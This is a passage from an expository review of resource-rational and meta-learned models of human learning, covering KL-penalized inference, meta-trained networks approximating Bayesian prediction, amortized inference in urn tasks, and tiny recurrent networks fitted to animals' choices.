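KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

and equals zero when the two are the same. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write out a general form of the trade-off. If option a has a cost G(a), the learner chooses π to minimise

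Σ π(a) G(a) + (1/γ) KL(π, π₀),

and the best choice is proportional to π₀(a) exp(−γG(a)). A large γ makes departures from the prior cheap, and a small γ makes them expensive.

This formula can also describe the biologist's beliefs. If each option is a possible mean length μ, and its cost is minus the logarithm of the probability of the measurements given μ, then the best distribution is proportional to p(μ) p(data | μ)^γ. When γ is 1, this is Bayes' theorem. Lower values reduce the weight of the three measurements relative to the prior.

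| γ | Estimated mean length (cm) | Distance moved from the prior (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.114 | 11.9 | 0.27 |

The last row reproduces the conservative biologist's estimate. Exact inference corresponds to a γ of 1, and adding a penalty for computation can only lower γ. In this example, the penalty can therefore explain conservatism but not the opposite error, base-rate neglect.

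Ortega and colleagues connect the distance between distributions to effort through an algorithm that draws options at random from the prior and stops at the first that is good enough. A single parameter sets how demanding the algorithm is. When they ran it on a million options, the number it inspected rose roughly in proportion to the parameter, with smaller and smaller gains in quality. Adding more options would have made no difference as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same. For this algorithm at least, the parameter controls how much work the learner does. These models don't penalize the complexity of the prior itself, so Binz and colleagues count them, like samplers and metareasoning, among those that limit only computational complexity.

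### Choosing airlines on ten routes

*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tested a limit of this kind on the knowledge that people carry from one task to the next. In the experiment, 305 people chose among three fictitious airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes. After each choice, they learned only whether the flight was on time, and they earned half a cent if it was. Each airline's punctuality varied between routes around a fixed average. The three averages were 20%, 50% and 80% for some participants and 40%, 60% and 80% for others. Combining each set of averages with either smaller or larger variation between routes gave four conditions.

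People improved within routes and across them. In the easiest condition, with widely spaced averages and little variation, the number of times they chose the best airline rose by about 0.29 per route, compared with only about 0.09 when the averages were closer together and the variation was equally small. Participants were therefore learning something about the airlines that helped them on the next route. Khosravi and colleagues call this process in people meta-learning, and the models involve no neural network.

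The researchers compared three kinds of model, all of which plan ahead over the ten flights of a route:

- The *no-transfer* model starts every route from scratch.
- The *full-integration* model considers 125 hypotheses about the three airlines' averages, updates their probabilities after every route by Bayes' theorem, and takes all of them into account when it plans.
- The *limited-draw* model updates the probabilities in the same way, but at the start of a route it draws D hypotheses at random and plans as if no others existed.

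If D is 1, a traveller who thinks Ascend is probably the best airline will usually start the next route on that assumption, but will sometimes start it convinced that Summit is better. As D grows, the behaviour approaches full integration. Every model also makes some of its choices at random.

The table gives the results for the easiest condition, in which 76 people made 7,600 choices. Each model uses the level of random choice that best fits the data. The last column converts the log-likelihood into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the airline the person chose. Pure guessing would give 0.333.

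| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One draw | −5,718 | 0.471 |
| Three draws | −5,845 | 0.463 |
| Six draws | −5,970 | 0.456 |
| Ten draws | −6,029 | 0.452 |
| No transfer | −6,062 | 0.450 |
| Full integration | −6,208 | 0.442 |

A single draw predicted people's choices best, and full integration did worse than no transfer at all. Full integration's best fit also treated nearly half of all choices as random, compared with about a third for the single draw. The difference in log-likelihood is overwhelming statistical evidence for one model over another, but it is modest per choice, and even the best model leaves most of what people did unexplained.

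The single-draw model also did better in the other three conditions, when the models planned only two or five flights ahead, and when the researchers predicted the choices of people whose data they had held back. It did better than a model without transfer whose choices become less random with practice, and better than three models that carry over each airline's past record without learning about the averages behind it. None of these other models includes a tendency to repeat the last choice, which might matter because a traveller who repeats choices out of habit will tend to stay with one airline, as will a traveller who commits to one hypothesis for a whole route.

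There is also some doubt about the benchmark, because the models treat an airline's average as worth only one flight of evidence. A single delay therefore lowers an airline's expected punctuality from 80% to 40%. In the easiest condition, routes varied so little that the average of such an airline was actually worth seven flights. Full integration thus makes the best use of somewhat mistaken assumptions, and a learner with the right assumptions would have relied more on earlier routes. All the meta-learning models share this mistake, so the comparison among them is still fair, but the distance between people and a true ideal observer could differ from their distance to full integration.

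The study is incomplete as a resource-rational analysis. Khosravi and colleagues found the value of D that fits best, but did not assign a penalty to the computation each draw requires or show that the benefit of one draw outweighs that penalty. The limit on draws also applies to only one step. The traveller who draws a single hypothesis still has to maintain exact probabilities for all 125 hypotheses and solve a planning problem over ten flights, and the model includes no penalty for either task.

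### Melodies as stored programs

Few models limit what a learner stores as well as how much work it does. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, developed one that does both. Their learner hears a melody and looks for a short program that reproduces it, such as "rise three steps from D" for D, E, F, G. It tries to minimise

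number of wrong notes + penalty weight × length of the program.

A program's length is the number of bits in an efficient code, which gives short codes to programs that the learner considers probable. Once the learner has used a piece of a program, it stores the piece in a library and can later refer to it with a brief pointer instead of writing it out again. One library holds patterns from the current melody, and another holds patterns that were useful across melodies. The melodies the learner has heard, and their order, therefore affect both how many bits a program takes to store and how easy it is to find.

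A search budget limits how many candidate programs the learner considers, and a separate backtracking budget limits how many earlier decisions it can revise. For example, a learner that hears D, E, F, B may settle for a simple four-note rise and accept one wrong note. If three more Bs follow, backtracking lets it reinterpret the sequence as a three-note rise and four Bs. A learner that cannot backtrack must keep its first interpretation, even if it has room to store a better one. In simulations, extra backtracking helped every model, while extra search helped only modestly once the library contained useful pieces.

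Zhou and colleagues then tested 96 people on five real melodies each. Participants learned a melody in segments of about 15 notes, first copying each segment with visual cues and then playing it from memory. After five segments, they had to continue the melody themselves. They got 46% of the notes wrong in recall, against 83% for random responses and 64% for a model that predicts each note from the one before. Their mistaken versions often had a shorter program than the original. Such simplifications were about five times as common as the next most frequent type of error, mistaken repetitions of earlier material. People also tended to pause where the model started a new piece of program, a pattern that could not have been detected from errors alone.

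The model with two libraries gave the best fit for 53 of the 96 participants. A version with one library was best for 21, a fixed grammar that learns nothing for 17, and two simpler models that store repeated notes or chunks for the remaining five. To check how well this method identifies the right model, the researchers fit all the models to simulated data. The two-library model had generated about 76% of the simulated datasets that it fit best. It also predicted people's continuations of the melodies better than the other models did, although its predictions of who would make more errors correlated only weakly with the actual differences between people (r = 0.23).

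The fitted limits suggest that people trade memory against computation. Participants who seemed able to store longer programs also seemed to search less (r = −0.24) and backtrack less (r = −0.20). These correlations are small, and the researchers estimated both quantities from the same responses, so errors in one estimate may have produced compensating errors in the other. The experiment did not reduce anyone's time to think or give anyone a second task. Zhou and colleagues propose these manipulations for future work, which would better test whether the two limits are separate.

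### Whether only meta-learned models can limit both

Binz and colleagues claimed in 2023 that, to their knowledge, meta-learning is the only class of resource-rational models that can take both algorithmic and computational complexity into account. If the claim is about models that limit both storage and work, the melody model is a counterexample. It has one limit on the length of programs and two on the effort of finding them, and a modeller can change each one separately. This separates storage from work more cleanly than removing hidden units from a network does.

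Binz and colleagues were writing about the cost of storing a learning algorithm, though, whereas Zhou and colleagues assign a cost to the program for a melody, which is what the learner has learned from that melody. Their learning algorithm consists of the grammar, the search procedure and the rules for updating the libraries. The researchers wrote all of these by hand, and the model assigns them no cost. The program is more like the hidden units of a recurrent network, which hold what the network has retained from the current sequence, than like its weights. The closest counterpart to the weights is the library of patterns that the learner carries from one melody to the next, and Zhou and colleagues say that their model leaves out the cost of maintaining and reorganising the libraries.

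Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal chess program is an older counterexample that fits the wording of the claim better. The program has to fit into eight megabytes and choose its moves before the clock runs out, so their definition limits both the storage and the running time of the program itself. The claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what other models can do in principle. But the definition gives a modeller no practical way to find the best program within those limits, let alone to compare it with a person. The work that Binz and colleagues cite had not limited storage and computation independently in one network either. One study reduced the number of hidden units and another penalized the weights. Meta-learning's more defensible advantage is practical. Its learning algorithm is a set of weights that training can adjust, so a modeller can penalize the storage the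 algorithm needs and let training find one that performs well enough to justify the penalty.

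## How meta-learning produces a learner

Meta-learning consists of two processes that run at different speeds. In the *inner loop*, a learner gets better at one task as data arrive, as when the biologist's predictions improve with each specimen of a new species. In the *outer loop*, a training procedure uses many tasks of the same kind to change the learner so that it learns better on the next one. Binz and colleagues note that the outer loop can change almost any part of a learner, such as the step size of a hand-written learning rule or the prior of a Bayesian model. They focus on the most ambitious version, which turns a network that learns nothing within a task into a complete learning algorithm. Of the versions they list, only this one produces learners that can be used in place of the optimum in a rational analysis.

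### The training algorithm

The procedure comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. For the insect problem, a recurrent network outputs two numbers at each step, an expected length m for the next specimen and a standard deviation s. Training then goes as follows:

1. Set the hidden units to fixed starting values.
2. Invent a species by drawing its mean length μ from a normal distribution with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 3 cm.
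3. Let the network predict the length of the next specimen.
4. Draw that length from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 2 cm, and record the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to it.
5. Feed the length into the network, which updates its hidden units, and return to step 3 until the sequence ends.
6. After a batch of, say, 100 species, add up the losses and change every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the total.
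7. Start again with new species. When the loss stops falling, freeze the weights.

Steps 3 to 5 are the inner loop, and step 6 is the outer-loop step. Binz and colleagues needed only about 30 lines of code for the whole procedure.

The log loss of a normal prediction with mean m and standard deviation s is ln(s√(2π)) + (x − m)²/(2s²), where x is the observed length. Suppose the first two specimens measured 16 and 12 cm and the third measures 15 cm. A network that predicted 13.3 cm with a standard deviation of 2.4 cm has a loss of about 2.05 nats. One that did not use the first two specimens and predicted 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3.6 cm has a loss of 3.16. One that predicted 13.3 cm with a standard deviation of only 0.5 cm has a loss of about 6. Training therefore favours realistic uncertainty as well as a good estimate.

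The network never receives μ. After the first specimen, it can lower its loss only by using the earlier lengths, so training pushes it to retain the useful information in them. Because step 1 resets the hidden units between species, the network cannot carry facts about one species over to the next. Training stores facts that hold for all species, such as the typical length of 10 cm, in the weights.

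### How a network with frozen weights still learns

After training, the network learns only through its hidden units, which continue to change with every observation. Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with coins. They trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses, each from a coin with a different unknown bias. It was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent network with extra units that control what the hidden units keep. If all biases are equally likely, the optimal probability of heads on the next toss is

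(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2),

which is 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. An optimal predictor thus needs to keep only two counts. When the researchers plotted the values of the hidden units, they found almost the same grid of states that a pair of counts would produce. Heads followed by tails led to nearly the same place as tails followed by heads.

There are limits to what a network can learn this way. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also trained networks on coins of every bias, then looked for inputs that would prepare them for a narrower problem. They found inputs that made the networks predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but none that did so for a coin equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. Tosses can narrow the plausible biases to a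 single value, but not to exactly two. Adapting the networks to the two-coin problem required changing their weights, which act as the learner's prior.

### Aitchison's theorem and the training objective

Aitchison's theorem, which justified the ideal observer as a benchmark, also explains why this training should lead to Bayesian inference. Let D be the data so far, p(x | D) the posterior predictive distribution for the next observation x, and r(x | D) any other forecast. Averaged over tasks and data, ln p(x | D) is at least as high as ln r(x | D).

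The proof, which Binz and colleagues give in full, compares the two forecasts for one set of data at a time. Among all the tasks that could have produced D, the unknown μ follows the posterior p(μ | D), so the next observation follows the average of p(x | μ) under that posterior. This average is p(x | D) itself. The expected advantage of p over r is therefore

Σ p(x | D) ln[p(x | D) / r(x | D)] = KL(p, r).

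A KL divergence is never negative. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z,

−KL(p, r) = Σ p ln(r/p) ≤ Σ p (r/p − 1) = Σ r − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0.

The two sides are equal only if r and p are the same. Because this holds for every D, it also holds on average. For continuous quantities such as lengths, integrals replace the sums.

To get from the theorem to a training objective, a modeller makes two substitutions. The theorem concerns the best of all possible forecasts, whereas training searches only the forecasts q that a given network can produce with some setting Θ of its weights. And since nobody can average over every possible sequence, training uses N simulated ones:

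maximise over Θ: (1/N) Σ ln q(xₙ | Dₙ, Θ).

This is the same as minimising the log loss in step 6. Genewein and colleagues add that the network's expected excess loss over a whole sequence, compared with the best possible predictor, is a KL divergence. It is zero only if the network makes the same predictions as the Bayesian predictor.

Nobody has to calculate a posterior. If we simulated billions of species and kept only those whose first three specimens measured almost exactly 16, 12 and 15 cm, their fourth specimens would average 13.8 cm with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm, as Bayes' theorem requires. The simulation produces histories and next observations in the right proportions, so the network only has to fit a function from histories to next observations. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning a hard problem of inference into a problem of regression.

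A well-trained insect network should therefore reproduce the exact Bayesian predictions, starting with a mean of 10.0 cm and a standard deviation of 3.6 cm before any data. Binz and colleagues trained such networks and found that their predictions closely resembled exact inference. The loss alone would have been a poor guide to how closely they matched, because a network could come within about 13% of the minimum expected loss without learning anything from the specimens. Over four specimens, the expected total loss is 9.6 nats for a perfect learner and 10.8 nats for a network that outputs the initial prediction every time.

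The output format can also limit what the network predicts. A normal distribution is exactly right for this problem, but if males and females differ in length and the biologist did not record their sex, the correct prediction may have two peaks. A network that outputs only m and s can then, at best, match the mean and spread of that prediction. Binz and colleagues suggest using more flexible outputs in such cases, for example mixtures of normal distributions.

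To call a trained network near-optimal, a modeller has to assume that the network can represent the right predictions, that training finds the weights that produce them, and that the training tasks are the right ones.

### Whether the network can represent the solution

In theory, a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so Binz and colleagues don't consider representation much of a problem. But the universal approximation theorem doesn't specify the width needed for a particular task.

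Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made the first broad comparison of meta-trained networks with exact solutions. They trained LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks and four *bandit* tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimum on all of them, but their internal states matched the optimal solution less closely. An optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same. A trained network may be in different states after the two sequences, because the training objective doesn't reward it for storing less information. A network that makes optimal predictions may therefore be far more complicated than it needs to be, which matters for a resource-rational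 analysis.

Later tests mostly used *transformers*, networks that can access every earlier item in a sequence instead of carrying forward a fixed set of hidden values. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer received tasks from several families and had to infer which family each task came from. After three or four examples, it predicted about as well as a Bayesian predictor given the family from the start.

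*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares several types of network on tasks with known solutions. In the matching task, 20 inputs correspond one-to-one to 20 outputs, and the network must rule out outputs that have already appeared. In the tracking task, a hidden state jumps among five values and produces a symbol at each step. The jump and symbol probabilities are new for every sequence and appear at its start. In the recall task, the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and must later complete some of them. For the first two tasks, the table shows the average difference in bits between the network's uncertainty and that of the exact solution.

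| Network | Matching (error) | Tracking (error) | Recall (correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain network without memory or look-back | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The LSTM did as well as the transformer at matching, no better than the plain network at tracking, and no better than chance at recall. Size does not explain this, since the LSTMs for the first two tasks had about 4.8 million weights and the transformers about 2.7 million. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed but not about something that changes. That may be too strong, because the LSTM might be able to represent a solution that this training procedure failed to find. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025), recurrent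 networks earned close to the optimal reward on slot machines whose payoffs switched over time, although the switching probabilities stayed the same across tasks, which may have made the problem easier.

Most meta-learned models of human learning use recurrent networks, so this result calls for some caution in interpreting them. If a small recurrent network departs from Bayesian inference in the same way people do, its size may not be the reason. Before attributing the departure to size, a modeller should check that a larger network of the same type, trained the same way, comes close to the optimum.

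### Whether training finds it

No theorem guarantees that adjusting weights step by step will lead to the best ones, but on simple tasks it usually does. Mikulik and colleagues repeated the training ten times from different random starting weights. The networks' behaviour varied at first but always ended up close to optimal.

In *reinforcement learning*, the network chooses actions and receives rewards, but nobody tells it which action would have been best. The theoretical argument still works with total reward in place of the log loss, so a policy that earns the most reward averaged over the training tasks is Bayes-optimal for them. But training is harder, because rewards are a much less informative signal.

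The best-known failure occurred in this setting. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a video game in which a player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. Hidden rules determine what each potion does, and the game draws a new set of rules for each episode of ten rounds. There are 167,424 possible sets, but some principles hold in all of them. For example, potions always come in pairs with opposite effects. A good player experiments early in an episode and then uses what it has learned.

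The ideal observer scored 284 points per episode. The two trained agents scored 156 and 140, and a simple program that used potions at random until a stone reached its highest value scored 146. An agent trained on a symbolic version without graphics still scored only 155, so the difficulty was not in seeing or moving. This agent's actions revealed the rules as a side effect, but it did not act on them and used as many potions in the last round as in the first.

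Wang and colleagues then also trained the agent to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present. This information was already in its input and revealed nothing about the hidden rules, yet the agent's score in the symbolic game rose close to the ideal observer's. The network must therefore have been able to represent a good solution that training on rewards alone had failed to find.

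Kuo and colleagues obtained a similar result with a much simpler game. One of ten slot machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which machine pays 5. The best policy is to play the eleventh machine once and then play only the machine that pays 5. A network trained only on rewards learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not use the information consistently. A network with almost the same architecture learned the optimal policy when it was also trained to predict its next observations and rewards. The researchers could tell that the first network's policy was not optimal because the optimal policy for this game is known. In a task without a known optimum, a modeller might have mistaken that policy for the rational one.

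### Whether the training tasks are the right ones

Even a perfectly trained network is optimal only for the tasks it was trained on. Suppose the means of real species vary by 1 cm around 10 cm, instead of the 3 cm in the simulation. After seeing one specimen of 16 cm, a person well adapted to the real world would predict 11.2 cm for the next, while the network would predict 14.2 cm. A researcher who trusted the network would mistake this person's prediction for conservatism.

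In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), transformers learned to predict numbers from a few examples, sometimes with a description of the task. When descriptions were as reliable in the test as in training, the networks came close to the Bayesian optimum. Networks whose training descriptions had been relevant 90% of the time continued to weight descriptions at about that reliability even when all of them were relevant. They gained only 60% of the benefit an optimal predictor would have gained from the descriptions. Relying on the old reliability was reasonable with no sign that anything had changed, so the shortfall wasn't a failure of training.

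A meta-learned network can also misweight data when test sequences differ in length from those in training. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a transformer that closely matched the exact Bayesian estimate at the training length. At other lengths, it behaved like a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to a power of roughly the training length divided by the test length. On sequences twice as long, it would give the data about half their proper weight. This would look like conservatism, and the same formula describes a learner penalized for departing from the prior, although this network faces no penalty for computation. On shorter sequences the power is above 1, so the data get too much weight, which resembles base-rate neglect. Other networks handle longer sequences better, including an LSTM that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps and ran for 30. Modellers can avoid the problem by training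 on sequences of the lengths that participants will see.

### Problems with no written prior or likelihood

The training algorithm needs example tasks but no formula for the prior or the likelihood. The insect simulation uses formulas only to generate those examples. A biologist with a large database of measurements from many species could draw species from it instead and train the learner in the same way. The biologist would not have to decide whether species' mean lengths follow a normal distribution, or write down how climate, genes and age combine to determine an insect's length.

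Meta-learning requires representative examples rather than known probabilities, which Binz and colleagues consider a major advantage over hand-built Bayesian models. They cite a model of how people learn relationships between quantities, whose designers assumed that people expect 98.8% of relationships to be linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% some other form. The model fitted human behavior well, but nobody knows how often such relationships occur in the world. Savage called a problem a "small world" if all the alternatives and their probabilities are known, and critics of rational analysis object that few problems of psychological interest meet this condition.

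That demand can still be hard to meet. If collectors prefer large specimens, a network trained on their database will overestimate the size of the insects the biologist finds in the field. The result also can't be checked against an exact solution, so the evidence that networks approximate Bayesian inference comes from problems that can be solved exactly, where a modeller needs networks least. The failures in the alchemy game and with the slot machines show that networks can go wrong in practice.

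A modeller can find out what prior a network has acquired. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes a method that uses only the network's predictions. The researcher starts with no data, draws a coin toss from the network's prediction, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats this many times. The proportion of heads in the sequence is one draw from the network's implicit prior over biases. Many such sequences give the whole distribution, and starting with some real tosses gives the posterior instead. For a transformer trained on coin tosses, the prior and posterior recovered this way were close to the exact ones. The same method could reveal what prior an insect network has learned from a database, but not whether the database was a fair sample.

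### A modeller's tool and a process in people

People and animals also learn to learn. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that monkeys became better at learning new problems after working through many with a common structure. The travellers who chose airlines more successfully on later routes did something similar. Some neuroscientists propose that the brain contains both loops. In the hypothesis that Binz and colleagues describe, dopamine slowly changes the connections in the prefrontal cortex, and the resulting network's activity then carries out fast learning within each task.

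Binz and colleagues, by contrast, mostly use meta-learning to calculate the optimal learner. The outer loop performs this calculation, and only the fully trained network is a model of a person. The millions of simulated insects are not meant to represent anything in a biologist's life. People's learning abilities might come from evolution, childhood or practice, and the model does not specify which.

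If meta-learning is a theory of how people acquire their learning abilities, a half-trained network might correspond to a child or a novice, and researchers can test whether people improve in the same order as the network. When meta-learning is only a tool, a half-trained network is an unfinished calculation whose errors have no psychological meaning. In that case, the large amount of computation used in training also doesn't count against a resource-rational model, because the resource limits that matter are those on storing and running the trained learner.

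## Limiting the number of hidden units

The most direct way to limit a meta-learned model is to give its network few hidden units. Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman did this in *A theory of learning to infer* (2020) to explain why people give too little weight to prior information in some problems and too little weight to new evidence in others. In their theory, people learn from earlier problems to go straight from a problem's description to an answer, instead of working out every problem from scratch. Their capacity for this is limited, so they become most accurate on the kinds of problem they meet most often.

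Researchers call this *amortized inference*, because it spreads computation over many problems. *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, describes a network that receives a prior, a likelihood and some data, and outputs a posterior. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average KL divergence between the network's answers and the exact posteriors, so a problem that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much. A large enough network can be accurate on all the problems, but in a small one, reducing errors on common problems means larger errors on rare ones. The network is not recurrent. It receives the whole problem at once, and its hidden units are the units between the inputs and the output. Removing some of them reduces both computation and storage, unlike the penalties on weights that other modellers use.

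### Why one unit cannot get every problem right

The standard task for studying these errors uses a wheel of fortune and two urns, F and J. Someone spins the wheel to select an urn and draws a ball from it. The participant knows how the wheel is divided and what each urn contains, sees the colour of the ball, and estimates the probability that it came from urn F. Bayes' theorem is simplest here in terms of log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]:

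log-odds of F = log-odds from the wheel + log-odds from the ball

Suppose six of the wheel's ten sections are labelled F, urn F contains eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J contains two red and eight blue. If the ball is red, the wheel contributes ln(6/4) = 0.41 to the log odds of urn F and the ball contributes ln(8/2) = 1.39. The total is 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 that the ball came from urn F.

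If the wheel and the urns were always the same, a single unit could solve this task exactly. Griffiths and colleagues show that a unit with the usual S-shaped curve computes the Bayesian posterior if its weights equal the right logarithms. In this example, the constant is 0.41, and the weight adds 1.39 for a red ball and subtracts 1.39 for a blue one.

In the actual task the wheel and the urns vary, so the network has to receive them as inputs. The contents of the urns should change how much the ball counts, but a unit can only add up its weighted inputs. With one weight for the colour of the ball, it must treat a red ball as equally strong evidence whatever the urns contain. Suppose that urn F is always the redder one, and that the urns are strong (nine red balls in ten against one in ten) or weak (six against four) equally often. Suppose also that the wheel favours each urn equally often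 and that the unit receives the wheel's log-odds directly. The unit then minimises log loss by treating every pair of urns as if the proportions of red were 75% and 25%. A red ball therefore always adds 1.10 to the log-odds of urn F, when it should add 2.20 with strong urns and 0.41 with weak ones.

The table shows the resulting answers when the wheel gives F a probability of 0.30 and the ball is red.

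| Learner | Answer with strong urns | Answer with weak urns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| One unit, 90% of training urns strong | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One unit, 50% of training urns strong | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One unit, 10% of training urns strong | 0.42 | 0.42 |

After equal training on both kinds of urn, the unit answers 0.56 for both. With strong urns this looks like conservatism, because the answer has moved up from 0.30 by only about half as much as it should. With weak urns it looks like base-rate neglect, because the answer favours F although the wheel should still make J more likely. Training mostly on one kind of urn nearly eliminates the error for that kind and makes the other error worse. More hidden units would solve the problem. For example, one could respond only to a red ball from strong urns, and the output could then add a correction.

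Dasgupta and colleagues' network differs from this illustration in some details. According to Griffiths and colleagues, its hidden units respond most strongly to inputs near a stored point, and its training objective uses the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order from log loss. It would therefore make somewhat different compromises. But it still makes both errors, and Binz and colleagues report that it did so with just one hidden unit.

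The form of the input matters as well as the number of units. If the unit received the log-odds from the ball already computed, it could add them to the log-odds from the wheel and make no errors. A modeller who attributes a bias to a small network is therefore also making an assumption about the form in which information reaches the network. Single neurons seem able to track log-odds in some circumstances. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* describes an experiment by Yang and Shadlen in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each of which provided evidence for one of two targets. The firing rates of neurons in the parietal cortex changed in proportion to the log-likelihood ratio of each shape. But this was the easy case, in which fixed weights are enough, because each shape always provided the same amount of evidence.

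### Believable problems and changed habits

Dasgupta and colleagues applied the theory to data from Cohen and colleagues (2017), in which people's answers were closer to those given by Bayes' theorem when the probabilities in the problem were believable. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) gives the example of a 50% base rate for pneumonia, which is hard to believe because far fewer than half the people one meets have had pneumonia.

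To simulate this, the researchers trained a network with two hidden units on problems whose correct answers followed a particular distribution. They then tested it on problems with the same distribution of answers, which stood for believable problems, and on problems with a different one. The network did much better on the familiar distribution, as people had on believable problems. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this refutes the idea of a general-purpose inference engine that works equally well on any probabilities. That conclusion seems too strong for these data alone. Someone who reads that half of all people have pneumonia may reasonably distrust the number and mix in what they already know, and even a perfect inference engine that did the same would give an answer scored as wrong.

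The researchers' own experiment avoids this difficulty, because nobody has prior beliefs about an arbitrary wheel and two urns. *CogBench* (2024), which reuses the task to test language models, describes the design. In one condition the ball was more informative than the wheel. The ball alone gave an urn a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, while the wheel alone gave 0.5 or 0.6. The other condition swapped these numbers. Participants worked through a series of such problems, so one group got practice with an informative ball and the other with an informative wheel.

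To measure how much weight people give to each source, researchers multiply the two terms of Bayes' theorem by separate weights:

log-odds of the answer = constant + a × log-odds from the wheel + b × log-odds from the ball

In exact inference, a and b are both 1 and the constant is zero. On their first trial, before any practice, people gave the two sources similar weights, both below 1. If both weights were 0.7, for example, the answer to the problem with six sections and eight red balls would be 0.78 instead of 0.86.

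The theory predicts that people who practise with informative balls will rely more on balls, and people who practise with informative wheels will rely more on wheels, even when both groups then face identical problems. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* reports that people did answer the same test problems differently depending on which problems they had practised. It also cites a 2018 study by Dasgupta and colleagues in which people's answers to one problem influenced their answers to the next, unrelated problem.

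These results are good evidence that the way people combine probabilities depends on experience, but weaker evidence that limited capacity is the cause, because the experiment varied the problems and not the capacity. A large network with little practice might also keep combining probabilities in the same way on unfamiliar problems. A participant might do the same after noticing that the wheel was rarely useful and ceasing to pay attention to it.

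*The Bayesian brain* explains conservatism by the penalty, described earlier, for moving away from the prior, which lowers only the weight of the evidence. The chapter cites a meta-analysis of urn experiments in which both weights were below 1, but the prior's weight was close enough to 1 that the chapter ignores the difference. The first-trial results from the wheel and urns fit this account less well, because people underweighted the prior and the evidence by similar amounts. A small trained network can underweight either one, which also makes it harder to refute unless the modeller knows what problems people have met before.

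Some evidence for the cost-based account comes from an experiment that changed a resource. Padamsey and colleagues restricted the food of mice that had to tell two striped patterns apart. The hungry mice did worse when the patterns were similar, and neurons in their visual cortex responded less selectively. The chapter interprets this as the brain saving energy by processing evidence less precisely. A comparable experiment on learning to infer would reduce people's capacity while keeping their practice the same.

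Measuring an assumed limit separately can also make it more credible. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, researchers estimated several computational limits from people's behaviour, then trained recurrent networks on the same task with different combinations of those limits. Networks without any of the limits found an optimal strategy quite unlike people's. A processing bottleneck moved the networks toward solving the task in stages, and a limit on working memory changed how much they reconsidered earlier decisions. The network with all the limits matched people best. Estimating the limits this way is more convincing than choosing the number of hidden units that gives the best fit, although the limits and the behaviour to be explained still came from closely related data.

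### Tiny networks fitted to choices

A modeller can also use a small network without assuming that people or animals have limited computational resources. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. After each trial, the network receives the subject's last action, where it led and whether it brought a reward, and outputs the probability of each possible next action. Training scores the network only on how well it predicts the subject's choices, including any mistakes.

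The researchers used six tasks. In reversal learning, one option is rewarded more often than the other, and their chances of reward swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each action usually leads to one of two states and sometimes to the other, and the states' chances of reward swap. A harder version also occasionally swaps which state each action usually leads to. The human tasks had more actions or more kinds of reward. The table gives the number of hidden units at which predictions of choices in trials held back from training were the best or close to it.

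| Task | Subjects | Choices or trials per subject | Hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | about 7,750 | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | about 8,500 | 2 |
| Two-stage with changing transitions | 17 mice | about 13,500 | 4 |
| Three human tasks | 918 to 1,961 people each | 150–200 | 5–20 |

In the animal tasks, these networks predicted choices better than more than 30 existing models, including ideal observers with full knowledge of the task, though the improvements were sometimes small. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, compared with two to ten in a typical cognitive model, so they needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from an individual subject before they did better. Human experiments are much shorter, so Ji-An and colleagues first fitted a large network to all the participants and then trained a small one for each person to reproduce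 the large network's predictions.

The number of hidden units in these models measures what the researchers call the dimensionality of behaviour, which is the smallest number of quantities from the past needed to predict future choices as well as possible. They checked this measure on simulated subjects with known strategies, and the best network had as many units as the strategy had variables. With real subjects, the number also depends on the amount of data, because a larger network can predict worse when there are too few trials to train it.

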